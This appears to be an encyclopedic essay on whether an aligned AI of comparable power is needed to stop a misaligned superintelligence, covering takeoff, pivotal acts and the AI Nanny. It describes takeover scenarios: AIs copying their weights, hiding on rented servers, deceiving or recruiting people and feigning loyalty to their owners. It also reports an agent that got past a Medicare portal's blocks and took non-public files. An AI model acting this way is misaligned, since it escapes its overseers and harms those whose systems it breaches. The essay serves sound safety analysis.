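# Whether only an aligned AI of comparable power can stop a misaligned superintelligence

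## The question and the terms it needs

Some writers on AI safety hold that only an aligned AI of comparable power could stop a misaligned superintelligence. They think a misaligned superintelligence would think and act too fast for any defence that people run themselves, so people would need an equally powerful AI on their side or would have to prevent anyone from building the hostile one. Bach, Berleant and Potapov wrote in *AIShield*, a programme statement for the Lifeboat Foundation, that "the best defense against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI." This is a weaker claim because it allows that other defences could also work, and much of the dispute is about whether they could.

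Suppose a company runs an AI in a data centre and has it do AI research, including work on its own successors. Over some months it becomes better than its supervisors at this work, and then at almost everything else. It also pursues a goal that nobody at the company meant it to have. It copies its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to rented machines in several countries, earns money there under false names, and obstructs every attempt to correct it. The company can cut the power to its own building, but the copies elsewhere would keep running. Security teams can hunt for them, governments can seize machines, and a rival company can use its own AI to try to stop the system. Someone who doubts that any of this would work will ask whether humans have an equally strong AI on their side, or why nobody prevented the situation a year earlier.

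### Terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. Brundage (2015), in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), similarly describes it as a system vastly above human level in virtually all areas. The breadth is essential. A chess program beats every human player but threatens nobody, because it can do nothing else. An AI that could also persuade, plan, break into computers and design machines would put people in a different position. Bostrom compares it to the position of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves.

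A *misaligned* AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would not accept. It need not be hostile. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) argue in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with the danger, that indifference to human survival could be enough to make an AI dangerous. An *aligned* AI reliably does what the people responsible for it intend. Older texts often use "Friendly AI", a term from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on the problem. This is a stricter standard, because a Friendly AI has good values of its own and would not choose to harm people even if it were free to rewrite itself. An AI that obeys a tyrant is aligned in the sense used here, but not Friendly.

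*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, perhaps by improving itself. It may last days or decades. The idea of a takeoff that feeds on itself goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he proposed that machines able to make themselves smarter would keep finding further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). Sotala and Yampolskiy list three ways a sudden jump could happen. A conceptual breakthrough might let AIs run on far less hardware. AIs on fast hardware might design still faster hardware. Or AIs might cross a threshold of intelligence beyond which they improve their own software more and more quickly. Copies of the first such system would be cheap, however much the original cost.

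*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a book chapter that much of the later debate starts from, compares a self-improving AI with the first nuclear reactor. The physicists added material to the reactor slowly and evenly, but the reaction did not grow at the same steady pace, because its growth depended on whether each fission set off, on average, slightly less or slightly more than one other. Self-improvement would have the same threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements, the chain dies out after about 1,700 improvements (1 divided by 0.0006), but if the average is 1.0006, the chain keeps growing until there is nothing left to improve.

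That determines whether the process runs away, but not how fast. At a factor of 1.0006, the rate of improvement doubles about every 1,200 rounds. In the reactor, 1,200 rounds took two minutes. If one round of AI self-improvement took an hour, the first doubling would take fifty days, and if a round took a week, it would take twenty-three years. Nobody knows the factor or the length of a round for a real system, and the factor need not stay constant. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this picture of self-improvement at length. Hanson expected slower growth spread over many systems, while Yudkowsky thought a single system might get far ahead of the rest of the world.

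If one did get far ahead, it might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bostrom, who gives the concept a chapter of his book, uses the term for a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough for one actor to take control of the world against all opposition. The actor could be a misaligned AI, or a government or company with an aligned one, so the concept appears both in descriptions of the danger and in some of the proposed remedies. The blogger pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes a big enough lead in AI would confer such an advantage.

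The EA Forum's reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* makes two qualifications. First, the advantage is relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have been enough to take over the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Second, domination may be much harder than destruction. An AI that wiped out most of humanity and perished in the attempt would never have had a decisive strategic advantage, so a defender could deny the attacker control of the world and still fail to keep people alive.

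*Comparable power* means thinking ability and resources that, taken together, are close enough to the attacker's to contest its plans. The runaway AI in the data-centre case may be the most capable mind on Earth, but at first it has only some rented machines and whatever money it can earn unnoticed. Suppose the defender is an older, less able model that runs on fifty times as many chips and has no need to hide, and that its operators can call on laboratories, courts and armed forces. It would lose if the two had equal resources, but with these advantages it may have comparable power.

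How long such a defender stays comparable depends on how quickly its opponent can turn ability into resources. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of the same chapter, mocks the notion that intelligence is no match for a gun, "as if guns had grown on trees". Humans began without claws or armour and invented the weapons they used to defeat lions and wolves. A defender with more resources but less intelligence therefore has a lead that shrinks over time, and in a fast takeoff it might shrink before anyone had decided to use it.

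### Three claims in one

People who say that only a good AI can stop a bad one often conflate three claims, and arguments for one may not support the others.

The *necessity* claim is that nobody could stop a misaligned superintelligence without an aligned AI of comparable power. The usual argument for this claim is that people are too slow. Refuting it would require showing that people could stop a misaligned superintelligence with weaker tools, for instance by finding and shutting down the machines it runs on.

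*Sufficiency* is the claim that people would be safe with such an AI on their side. This does not follow from necessity, because people who are too slow to fight a superintelligence may need help that still fails to protect them. No shield can stop a nuclear explosion, as Yudkowsky notes, and the states that have nuclear weapons rely on the threat of retaliation. Equal arsenals do not protect a city if somebody fires. If attack also proves much easier than defence for superintelligent systems, an equally powerful AI on the human side might be able to do little more than retaliate. Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that it is not enough for some advanced AIs to be safe, and that any adequate proposal must also ensure that most or nearly all of the others are either safe or unable to do considerable harm.

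The *timing* claim is that the aligned AI must act before the misaligned one exists. Yudkowsky illustrates it with two AIs that are nearly equal by most measures. One solves protein folding three days before the other and reaches molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom) six hours before it. That six-hour lead could be enough for it to shut down its rival's work. On this view, an aligned AI that is only slightly behind could still be too late.

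People can accept some of these claims and reject others. One person may think that an aligned AI of comparable power is necessary but not sufficient, and conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence at all. Another may think that such an AI would be sufficient, but that ordinary computer security would be too. A third may think that everything has to be done beforehand but give AI no part in it, since a treaty that prevents the dangerous system from being built also acts in time.

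### Yudkowsky's three kinds of strategy

Yudkowsky's chapter sorts proposals for reducing the risk by how many people have to cooperate. A *unanimous* strategy needs everyone, so a few defectors can wreck it. A *majoritarian* strategy needs most people, or most members of an existing body such as a legislature or the United Nations. A *local* strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. He thinks unanimous strategies are unworkable, although people still propose them. He thinks majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed if their supporters have decades to work on them, but local ones are usually the most practical, because raising a hundred million dollars, though hard, is far easier than achieving worldwide political change.

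He then works out what AI would have to be like for each to be the right choice, and splits the local strategy into an easy case and a hard one.

| Who has to succeed | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Most people | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones. |
| One group, easy case | The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage alone, and even a single Friendly AI, with human help, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. |
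| One group, hard case | The first AI past some key threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unfriendly, and can keep hostile AIs from arising or doing harm if it is Friendly. |
| Everyone | A single AI can destroy humanity even when Friendly AIs protect it, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. |

The right-hand column lists facts about the technology, which Yudkowsky argues people can no more choose than they can choose the speed of light. If the last row were true, humanity would be doomed, because somebody would eventually build the fatal system. He thought this combination unlikely. By the same reasoning, he argued that AIs that stop improving themselves at a fixed level for safety change nothing unless they can defeat the AIs that don't stop or prevent them from being created.

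He bet on the hard local case, in which the first AI to cross the threshold decides the outcome and therefore has to be Friendly. He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely course, though he offered no calculation. He also argued that preparing for them made sense even if they never came, because an AI designed to stay Friendly under extreme conditions should stay so under mild ones, just as a bridge built for trucks will carry cars. This argument is reasonable as engineering but applies less well to politics. A group that sets out to be first may lead others to hurry, which would be harmful if takeoff turned out to be slow and a majority of well-made AIs would have been enough.

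The AI researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a single guardian but didn't think it had to be Friendly in the full sense. He thought nobody yet knew how to build Friendly AI. Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* describes his alternative, a mildly superhuman "AI Nanny" with surveillance powers that would hold back other AIs until someone had solved the safety problem.

### Five positions

Five answers to the data-centre case have grown out of these ideas. Advocates of a *pivotal act* want one group to use an aligned AI for a single large action that ends the danger of anyone else building a misaligned superintelligence. Advocates of a *pivotal process* want many institutions to each carry out part of the same kind of change. A third camp expects many aligned AIs, held by different companies and governments, to keep a misaligned one in check. A fourth thinks people and ordinary institutions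 can defend themselves with good security, the law and weaker AI tools, without an AI as powerful as the misaligned one. The last group trusts no defender and concludes that the only protection is to keep anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence.

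## The case that only an equal can stop a superintelligence

All five positions respond to the same argument. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make most of it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The sixth chapter is titled "We'd Lose", and on the book's companion page of the same name they call trying to counter, contain or keep up with superintelligent AIs "a dicey affair".

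Proponents argue that a misaligned superintelligence would think much faster than people and find plans they could not foresee. It could run in many copies and would keep improving during the conflict. Human institutions need days or months to notice a threat, agree on a response and act. They conclude that people would lose, and that only a system with the same advantages would have a chance of stopping it.

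Yudkowsky and Soares make little use of the last step, because they want to halt AI research and don't propose building a defender. Some of their critics accept the earlier steps. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, faults their book for leaving important assumptions undefended but grants that a superintelligence could probably kill us.

### Speed

Bostrom's book describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, with a gap roughly like the one between humans and chimpanzees. The argument usually assumes an opponent with all three advantages. Bostrom thought a system with any one of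 them could develop the technology for the other two.

Speed is the easiest advantage to quantify. Bostrom notes that a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a processor runs about two billion cycles in the same time. This ratio of ten million to one suggests that thinking can be faster than it is in humans, though not by the same factor, because one thought may take a machine a huge number of cycles. In his example, a mind running at 10,000 times human speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon.

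Such a mind does 10,000 days of thinking, or about 27 years' worth, in one day. It does nearly fourteen months' worth in an hour and about a week's worth in a minute. If a security team notices something odd at six in the evening and meets at eight the next morning, the AI will have had the equivalent of sixteen years to consider what the team might do.

Nobody has measured this figure, since it describes a machine that doesn't exist. It also covers only thinking, and a fast mind would still have to wait for factories, deliveries and experiments. People who trust ordinary defences rely heavily on these physical limits.

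Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made an early version of the speed argument in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that humans solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left natural selection. He applied this to confining an AI, which he compared to a prisoner whose guards think a million times more slowly than he does. A year for the prisoner would last about half a minute for the guards, and over several of his own years he could surely come up with helpful advice that would also set him free.

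One reply is that people could speed themselves up, for instance with brain implants. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, another page of the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Model T. Such a horse may be possible in principle, but nobody could have built one as early as the car. And if an implant let a person control ten computers at once, an AI could do the same "ten thousand times faster, while controlling a million computers at once". They still favour research on human enhancement, because smarter people might find another way out.

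### Plans that nobody foresees

People can make up for some of their slowness as defenders by agreeing on responses in advance or setting up machines to cut a connection automatically. These remedies fail against a move that the defenders do not understand, and extra time may not help then either.

In chess, extra thinking time often fails to make up for weaker ability. A grandmaster in a simultaneous exhibition plays thirty amateurs at once and wins nearly every game, even though each amateur has several minutes to think for every few seconds the grandmaster spends at the board. An amateur who thinks for longer mostly examines more of the moves an amateur would consider. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

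Yudkowsky has long used chess to answer people who ask exactly how an AI would win. Someone playing the best chess program can't predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as it does, but he can predict that he will lose. So it doesn't count against Yudkowsky and Soares that they can't describe the winning plan, though it does mean nobody can check the plan for flaws.

This makes defense hard because people guard against the attacks they can list. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, recaps Bostrom's list of what a superintelligence might do. The list includes breaking into software all over the world, manipulating people, getting rich quickly and designing cheap weapons that overpower armies. It also includes better planning, and a good planner would not attempt a takeover that people might detect and stop. If that is right,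 people might see no attack until it was too late to respond.

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to the Aztecs as the Spanish ships arrived, with no way to guess what guns were. AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes such conquests in more detail. Hernán Cortés got into Tenochtitlán, an island city of more than 200,000 people, by asking for an audience with the emperor. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him. When a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him, he defeated it and took the survivors into his army. The Spaniards made a move that the Aztecs had not prepared for, even though they did not think any faster than the Aztecs.

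The rest of the story is less favourable to the argument. Once the inhabitants saw what had happened, they rebelled and besieged Cortés in the palace. He took the city only in 1521, with the help of many thousands of local allies and after smallpox had killed a large part of the population. The Aztecs hadn't anticipated his move, but they understood it afterwards, and a defender who survives that kind of surprise can learn from it. The argument holds only if the opponent's first surprise is decisive or the opponent never runs out of new ones. Chess doesn't settle whether such an opponent is possible, because both players see the whole board, while much in a real conflict depends on hidden facts and luck. Nobody knows how much additional intelligence helps with those. This premise has less direct evidence for or against it than any of the others.

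### Winning by numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their list of questions on the chapter that the hard part is getting computers to solve a problem at all, and that computers can soon afterwards solve it quickly and in large volume. This is their reply to the possible objection that one AI, however clever, is no match for a civilisation.

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks that numbers alone would be enough for AIs to defeat humanity. He supposes that the AIs are only about as capable as people who work remotely from a computer, and that for some reason they coordinate to overthrow humanity. He bases his estimate of their numbers on the fact that training a model takes far more computing than running it. In round figures, if training needs 10³⁰ operations and one working copy needs 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year, the computing used for training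 could run about 300 million copies for a year.

Karnofsky used figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate that there could be several hundred million copies of the first such system, which he imagined appearing around 2036. That is over a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and could research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, so their number might soon reach billions.

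Karnofsky thinks AIs would get around people switching off their servers by establishing a few places safe from shutdown, though he concedes that the threat of shutdown would make things harder for them. They could recruit human allies, through deceit, threats or honest promises of better treatment later, and have them rent property and machines. Or they could stay where they were and pretend to work for the company that owned the servers. He thinks keeping AIs scarce would not solve the problem, because a single AI would then find plenty of server space and few competitors for it.

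In this version of the argument, the attackers are no cleverer than people and win because there are so many of them, so the defending AIs need not be superintelligent. They need enough chips, and people own nearly all of the chips at the outset. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on AIs all over the world taking the same side, including most of those that people were counting on for help. He acknowledges this when he considers whether rival companies and governments would hold one another in check, answering that what matters is the total number and resources of the AIs compared with those of humans. That comparison would be very different if half of the AIs stayed loyal to people.

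Self-improvement makes a hostile AI harder to plan against. Suppose its ability, by some measure, doubles every month. Investigators study it, and three months later a government puts their plan into effect. By then the AI is eight times as able as the one they studied. The likelihood of such rapid improvement depends partly on where the AI is running. AI research takes a lot of computing, so a system that has to hide on rented machines might improve much more slowly than one that still has free use of its developer's data centre.

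### What present systems can do

No current system is nearly as capable as the superintelligence in this argument, but tests of hacking ability bear on part of it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of an Anthropic model on a simulated corporate network. Institute staff designed a 32-step attack, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that it would take a human about 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network and told it to attack. It completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

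Mythos Preview failed the institute's second simulation, which involved industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a later version finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete both simulations. With only ten attempts, luck could explain much of the difference between 3 and 6. Luck is less likely to explain the longer trend. No model could solve the institute's expert-level hacking exercises before April 2025, and about a year later Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them.

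These results show that a model can carry out a long attack with nobody guiding each step. They provide little evidence about speed, because the AI Security Institute measured progress against the amount of text the models processed rather than time. They also don't show much strategic depth, since the institute's staff had built the network and knew a way through it. The simulations were also easy in some respects. The institute notes that they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

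### Eighty-four days

The premise that institutions are slow is the easiest to test. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress in AI would force the world to deal with major challenges "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for". An incident in Australia in 2026 shows how long institutions can take now, even when the AI is not trying to hide.

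On 18 June, an OpenAI agent, an AI that carries out tasks on its own, was looking for figures on public medical spending during an internal test. It tried a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the portal blocked some of its requests. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent then found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and retrieved files that were not public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese acknowledged that the Australian government's systems failed to detect this (Jose and Thomas, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, 2026).

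The table combines dates from Diario TI's *Un agente de OpenAI accedió sin autorización a un portal de Medicare* (2026) with the Information Age chronology, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team has a record of the breach | 12 August | 55 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 84 |
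| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 85 |
| The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 93 |
| OpenAI and the agency hold their first technical talk | 22 September | 96 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 98 |

An AI thinking at 10,000 times human speed would have done 2,300 years of human thinking in the 84 days before the government had any notice. A hostile AI would have needed far less time to use what it had found.

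However, most of the delay had little to do with slow deliberation, since nobody seems to have noticed the breach for nearly two months. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed billions of test and training runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It then took four more weeks to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It wrote to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which the agency's staff didn't check for almost 36 hours. Better monitoring and a direct line to the right official could have removed most of these delays, even if nobody had thought any faster.

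The stakes were also low. The portal was an old system that held aggregate statistics, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor" in Information Age's earlier report *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Officials would presumably respond faster to a breach of a power grid. But lasting remedies have come slowly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), in November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review, one of which was to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents. Dedicated legislation may follow in 2027.

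### From human failure to an equal AI

Even if every premise is true and people would lose on their own, an equal AI would help them only if they had one, it stayed on their side, and defending were not much harder than attacking. The premises establish none of these conditions, and some premises are reasons to doubt that an equal AI would help.

The case assumes rapid self-improvement, which gives people more reason to want an equal on their side but also makes one less likely to exist when they need it. If the leading AI can far surpass humanity within weeks, it can probably also far surpass the next-best AI, which may have started a few months later. In a slow takeoff, several similar systems might exist together, but people would also have more time to defend themselves in other ways.

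The defender's loyalty is a problem because its makers would have to succeed where the attacker's makers failed, probably with similar methods. Their success would also be hard to verify. If a hostile superintelligence's plans are too deep for people to follow, a friendly one's would be too. If the defender asked for control of a power station, its makers would have to trust its claim that this was part of the defence.

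In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that this dependence is likely. He expects AIs to do most of the work of detecting and correcting bad behaviour by other AIs, because decisions will come quickly and because parties to a conflict often make it complex on purpose. Good AI keeps bad AI in check in his optimistic scenarios too. But he points out that this requires humanity to trust all of these systems, and that even in the good scenarios the AIs could eventually take over if they acted together. People do well in those scenarios because they wait until they are confident that the AIs would not try.

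Even a loyal AI of equal power might be at a disadvantage. If two systems think equally fast and deeply, the outcome depends on what each has to do. The attacker may need only one way of killing a great many people, while the defender has to block all of them. The defender may also need its operators' permission to act. If they take a day to approve a plan, an attacker that runs at 10,000 times human speed gains 27 years of thought, and the defender can't use its own speed while it waits. Greater resources might still let the defender make up for the delay.

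The argument also jumps from people alone to an AI as powerful as the attacker, skipping people with good tools, including AI systems much weaker than the attacker. A simple monitoring program might have flagged the Medicare breach the same night. But such a program catches only what somebody thought to look for, so its value against a superintelligence depends on how far the superintelligence's plans went beyond what people had imagined.

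## The pivotal act: using one aligned AI to prevent the rest

If people would lose a fight with a misaligned superintelligence, they could try to prevent the fight. That is the aim of a *pivotal act*, a term from Yudkowsky. An aligned AI would carry out the act while its opponents were still ordinary companies, governments and hobbyists, so it would not have to beat a hostile superintelligence.

### What counts as pivotal

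Yudkowsky's 2015 article *Pivotal act*, written for Arbital, a website of reference articles on AI alignment, defines the term as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". He set the bar that high because he expected researchers to stretch the term to cover their own work on the grounds that it might help somehow. One of his examples of something that falls short is an AI that its makers allow only to confirm that theorems they chose in advance have proofs. It would advance mathematics, which is useful for alignment research. But many other things advance mathematics too, and companies would go on building more powerful AIs as before.

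He explains the difference with a deck of cards. Most of the cards are ordinary inventions, and the few aces are superintelligences, red if they are good for humanity and black if they are not. Dealing continues until an ace turns up, so if 10 per cent of the aces are red, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome. Raising that share to 90 per cent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome, but would change the odds too little to be pivotal. Dealing 1 per cent more slowly is not pivotal either, because it delays the first ace slightly without changing its colour.

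By this test, neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market is a pivotal act. Making some people far smarter than anyone alive today might be one, as might using an AI to prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising. Yudkowsky considers a world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies a borderline case. His definition therefore doesn't require an AI or a single actor, but most people who argue about pivotal acts have in mind one group using an aligned AI to shut down all its rivals.

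The meaning of "pivotal" has changed. It first covered catastrophes as well as rescues, so an AI that killed everyone would have been a pivotal event. By late 2021, researchers used the word only for events that secure a good outcome or make one much more likely. The term caught on when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released a series of conversations from that year, and many people picked it up from context. Raemon (2022) complained in the LessWrong post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that these people were using it for anything that delays advanced AI by a few years or decades.

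A delay can be half of a pivotal act. One commenter under Raemon's post gave the example of a second plan that is sure to succeed if humanity survives six more years, in which case a six-year delay would be enough. Without such a plan, or a way to extend the delay as long as necessary, the same disaster happens later.

### Burning all the chips

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which companies train and run most large AI models. *Pivotal act* on Issa Rice's wiki quotes an earlier version from a 2021 conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, "Build self-replicating open-air nanosystems and use them (only) to melt all GPUs." These would be microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and destroy the chips wherever they are. Most of the difficulty is in making sure they are used only for that. Machines that can search every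 building on Earth and destroy one kind of object could presumably destroy other kinds, so the AI that designed them would have to be one that could do enormous harm but didn't.

Yudkowsky offers shutting down every GPU in the world as an example of a pivotal act, not as a proposal. He thinks all known pivotal acts are too extreme to discuss publicly, so he wanted an example he could honestly disown. He says it would take a slightly more powerful AI than is needed to keep others from destroying the world a few months or years later. He thinks anyone with a new alignment method should ask whether it could align an AI powerful enough to shut down the GPUs. In his view, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because they work only for weaker AIs.

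A gentler example on Arbital is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one ordinary month, each researcher would have more than 800 years to work on alignment and check the results. They might still fail, but they would no longer be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, and Yudkowsky considers that enough to make the scan pivotal.

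This would be far easier to defend in public than destroying other people's property, but not much easier to do. In Yudkowsky's version, the AI builds the scanner with molecular nanotechnology. It also has to work out how to copy minds faithfully without simulating whole brains as tests, because its makers have restricted it from modelling people in much detail. An AI that could do all this would have many of the abilities needed to melt the chips.

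### Why a weak AI would not be enough

A *weak pivotal act* would need only an AI too weak to be dangerous. If such an act existed, AI developers could skip the hardest part of alignment. Yudkowsky holds that none exists.

Because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. Holding back would only postpone the problem. Building something harmless doesn't help either, he argues, just as building a sponge does not stop a careless company from destroying the world six months later. The pivotal act has to affect every other project, including those whose owners will resist.

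People who want to stop all these projects can't do so now because their opponents are about as capable as they are. An AI that changes this must be able to do things people couldn't have worked out themselves, since otherwise they would have no reason to wait for it. But an AI that can outwit and overpower every rival laboratory can probably do the same to its own operators. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

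This argument works well against proposals like his own example of letting a language model loose on social media to improve public debate, but it isn't a proof. Some things that people understand well also go undone because they would take too many workers. Watching every large data centre around the clock, for example, would take far more trained inspectors than anyone employs, but no superhuman insight. Thousands of copies of a mediocre AI could do much of that work. They would still need the consent of each country's government to enter, so most of the act would be diplomacy.

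In *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes putting an emulated human in charge of monitoring the whole world for dangerous AI, because he thinks it would be more like us and therefore less risky. Its motives might well be easier to understand. But it would be able to monitor and control every place on Earth, and humans have a poor record with absolute power.

### The AI Nanny

Turchin was adapting Goertzel's AI Nanny, an older idea related to the pivotal act. Unlike burning all GPUs, which would be a single act, the Nanny would govern for generations. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, gives it surveillance powers and a huge force of robots. It would prevent people from developing any technology that threatened its work, and would help abolish disease and scarcity. Its designers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its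 own intelligence. Within 200 years, a figure Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary, it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel thought that nobody could halt the advance of technology, and that doing great damage would take less and less money and skill while people became less and less able to keep watch. He also thought a Nanny would be much easier to build than a Friendly AI. He considered a permanent ban on new technology undesirable, so his proposal had a time limit. A year later, his *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) included the option of a Nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

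According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel's list of goals supports their argument. The Nanny is supposed to avoid anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. To follow this rule, it would have to predict what billions of people would think of plans they had never heard of, and a mistake could be disastrous. As a safeguard, Goertzel proposed that the Nanny listen to thoughtful people who told it that it had misunderstood its goals, but he conceded that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

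The Nanny would also be powerful. Goertzel puts it as far above humans as humans are above apes, which is roughly the gap Bostrom uses to describe a quality superintelligence. Anyone who expects humanity to lose to a misaligned superintelligence should therefore expect humanity to lose to a misaligned Nanny. Goertzel replies that an AI has no reason to turn selfish, because power's corrupting effect comes from human psychology. He may be right, but that doesn't help if the designers got the Nanny's goals wrong from the start.

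### When such an act would be necessary

A pivotal act might be possible but unnecessary. Eli Tyre, who has written about conflict between advanced AIs, gave two conditions under which it would be necessary, which Herd (2024) quotes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* First, powerful AIs must end up fighting with a technology or method that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side. Second, it must be possible to develop and use that technology either cheaply or quietly.

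If neither attacking nor being more intelligent gave an advantage, people with plenty of resources and slightly weaker AIs could hold off a stronger AI. If the decisive weapon were expensive and hard to hide, governments could look for it and ban it. Nuclear weapons favour the attacker, but they require scarce uranium and are complicated to develop, and only nine states have them. If a weapon favours the attacker and can be built in secret, neither defence nor a ban is reliable, and the remaining option is to stop anyone from building the AI that would invent it.

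Tyre thinks his conditions are likely to hold because the attacker chooses where to attack. Suppose there are ten ways to attack, and the defender independently has an 80 per cent chance of being able to win against each. The chance that the defender wins against all ten is only about 11 per cent, and an attacker clever enough to find a way that the defender can't stop will use it. New inventions keep adding more ways to attack. But the calculation is worrying only if at least one of the successful attacks would be decisive by itself, and winning on one front does not always win the war. Germany lost the First World War even though its submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping.

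### Herd's dilemma

Herd argues that disaster may follow even if researchers succeed in making AIs that obey orders. In a slow takeoff, the first such AI could not build chip-melting nanomachines. Its owners would have to break into rivals' computers to sabotage their projects, then set up elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. This might fail or escalate into a nuclear war. A company might not dare to try. A government would be more likely to try, but also more likely to start a war. In the original post, Herd guessed that nobody would do it.

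In that case, more and more groups get self-improving AIs. Eventually someone orders their AI to hide, build self-replicating factories, and keep developing weapons until it has one that will win. Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma with a single round, since the losers get no chance to retaliate. Each owner does better by attacking, whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if nobody attacked. He expects the worst people to strike first, because more ethical ones hesitate to risk mass destruction.

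The risk depends heavily on the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 1 per cent chance per year of giving the order. With five owners, the chance that at least one gives it is about 5 per cent in the first year and 40 per cent over ten years. With a hundred owners, it is 63 per cent in the first year. Herd thinks a handful of governments might live with such AIs for a while, but not indefinitely.

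A commenter under the post found a contradiction in this. If the first attacker wins, it must have prevented everyone else from building a rival, which is what a pivotal act does, so a pivotal act can't have been that difficult. If preventing rivals is too difficult, the first attacker doesn't really win, because someone will soon build a new AI that displaces it.

Herd accepted that the same capabilities would serve for an attack and a pivotal act, but replied that the people who had them might not use them for a good end. Cautious owners could put off the act until it had become even bloodier, and a ruthless owner might act first. Timing is also a problem for the objection, because an attacker can strike after years of hidden growth, while a pivotal act has to come before self-improving AIs have spread, when the AI that carries it out is less capable. And someone who would accept a hundred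 million deaths has options that a decent group would refuse. If Herd is right about the first attacker, the objection does establish that somebody could carry out a pivotal act at some point, but not that the right people could do it in time.

AI companies and governments might hesitate to carry out a pivotal act for practical reasons. Another commenter pointed out that it would be illegal, since it means breaking into other people's and other countries' computers and damaging property, and in 2024 saw no sign that any AI company was planning one. Governments might be more willing, but the United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb, even though this could have preserved the American monopoly.

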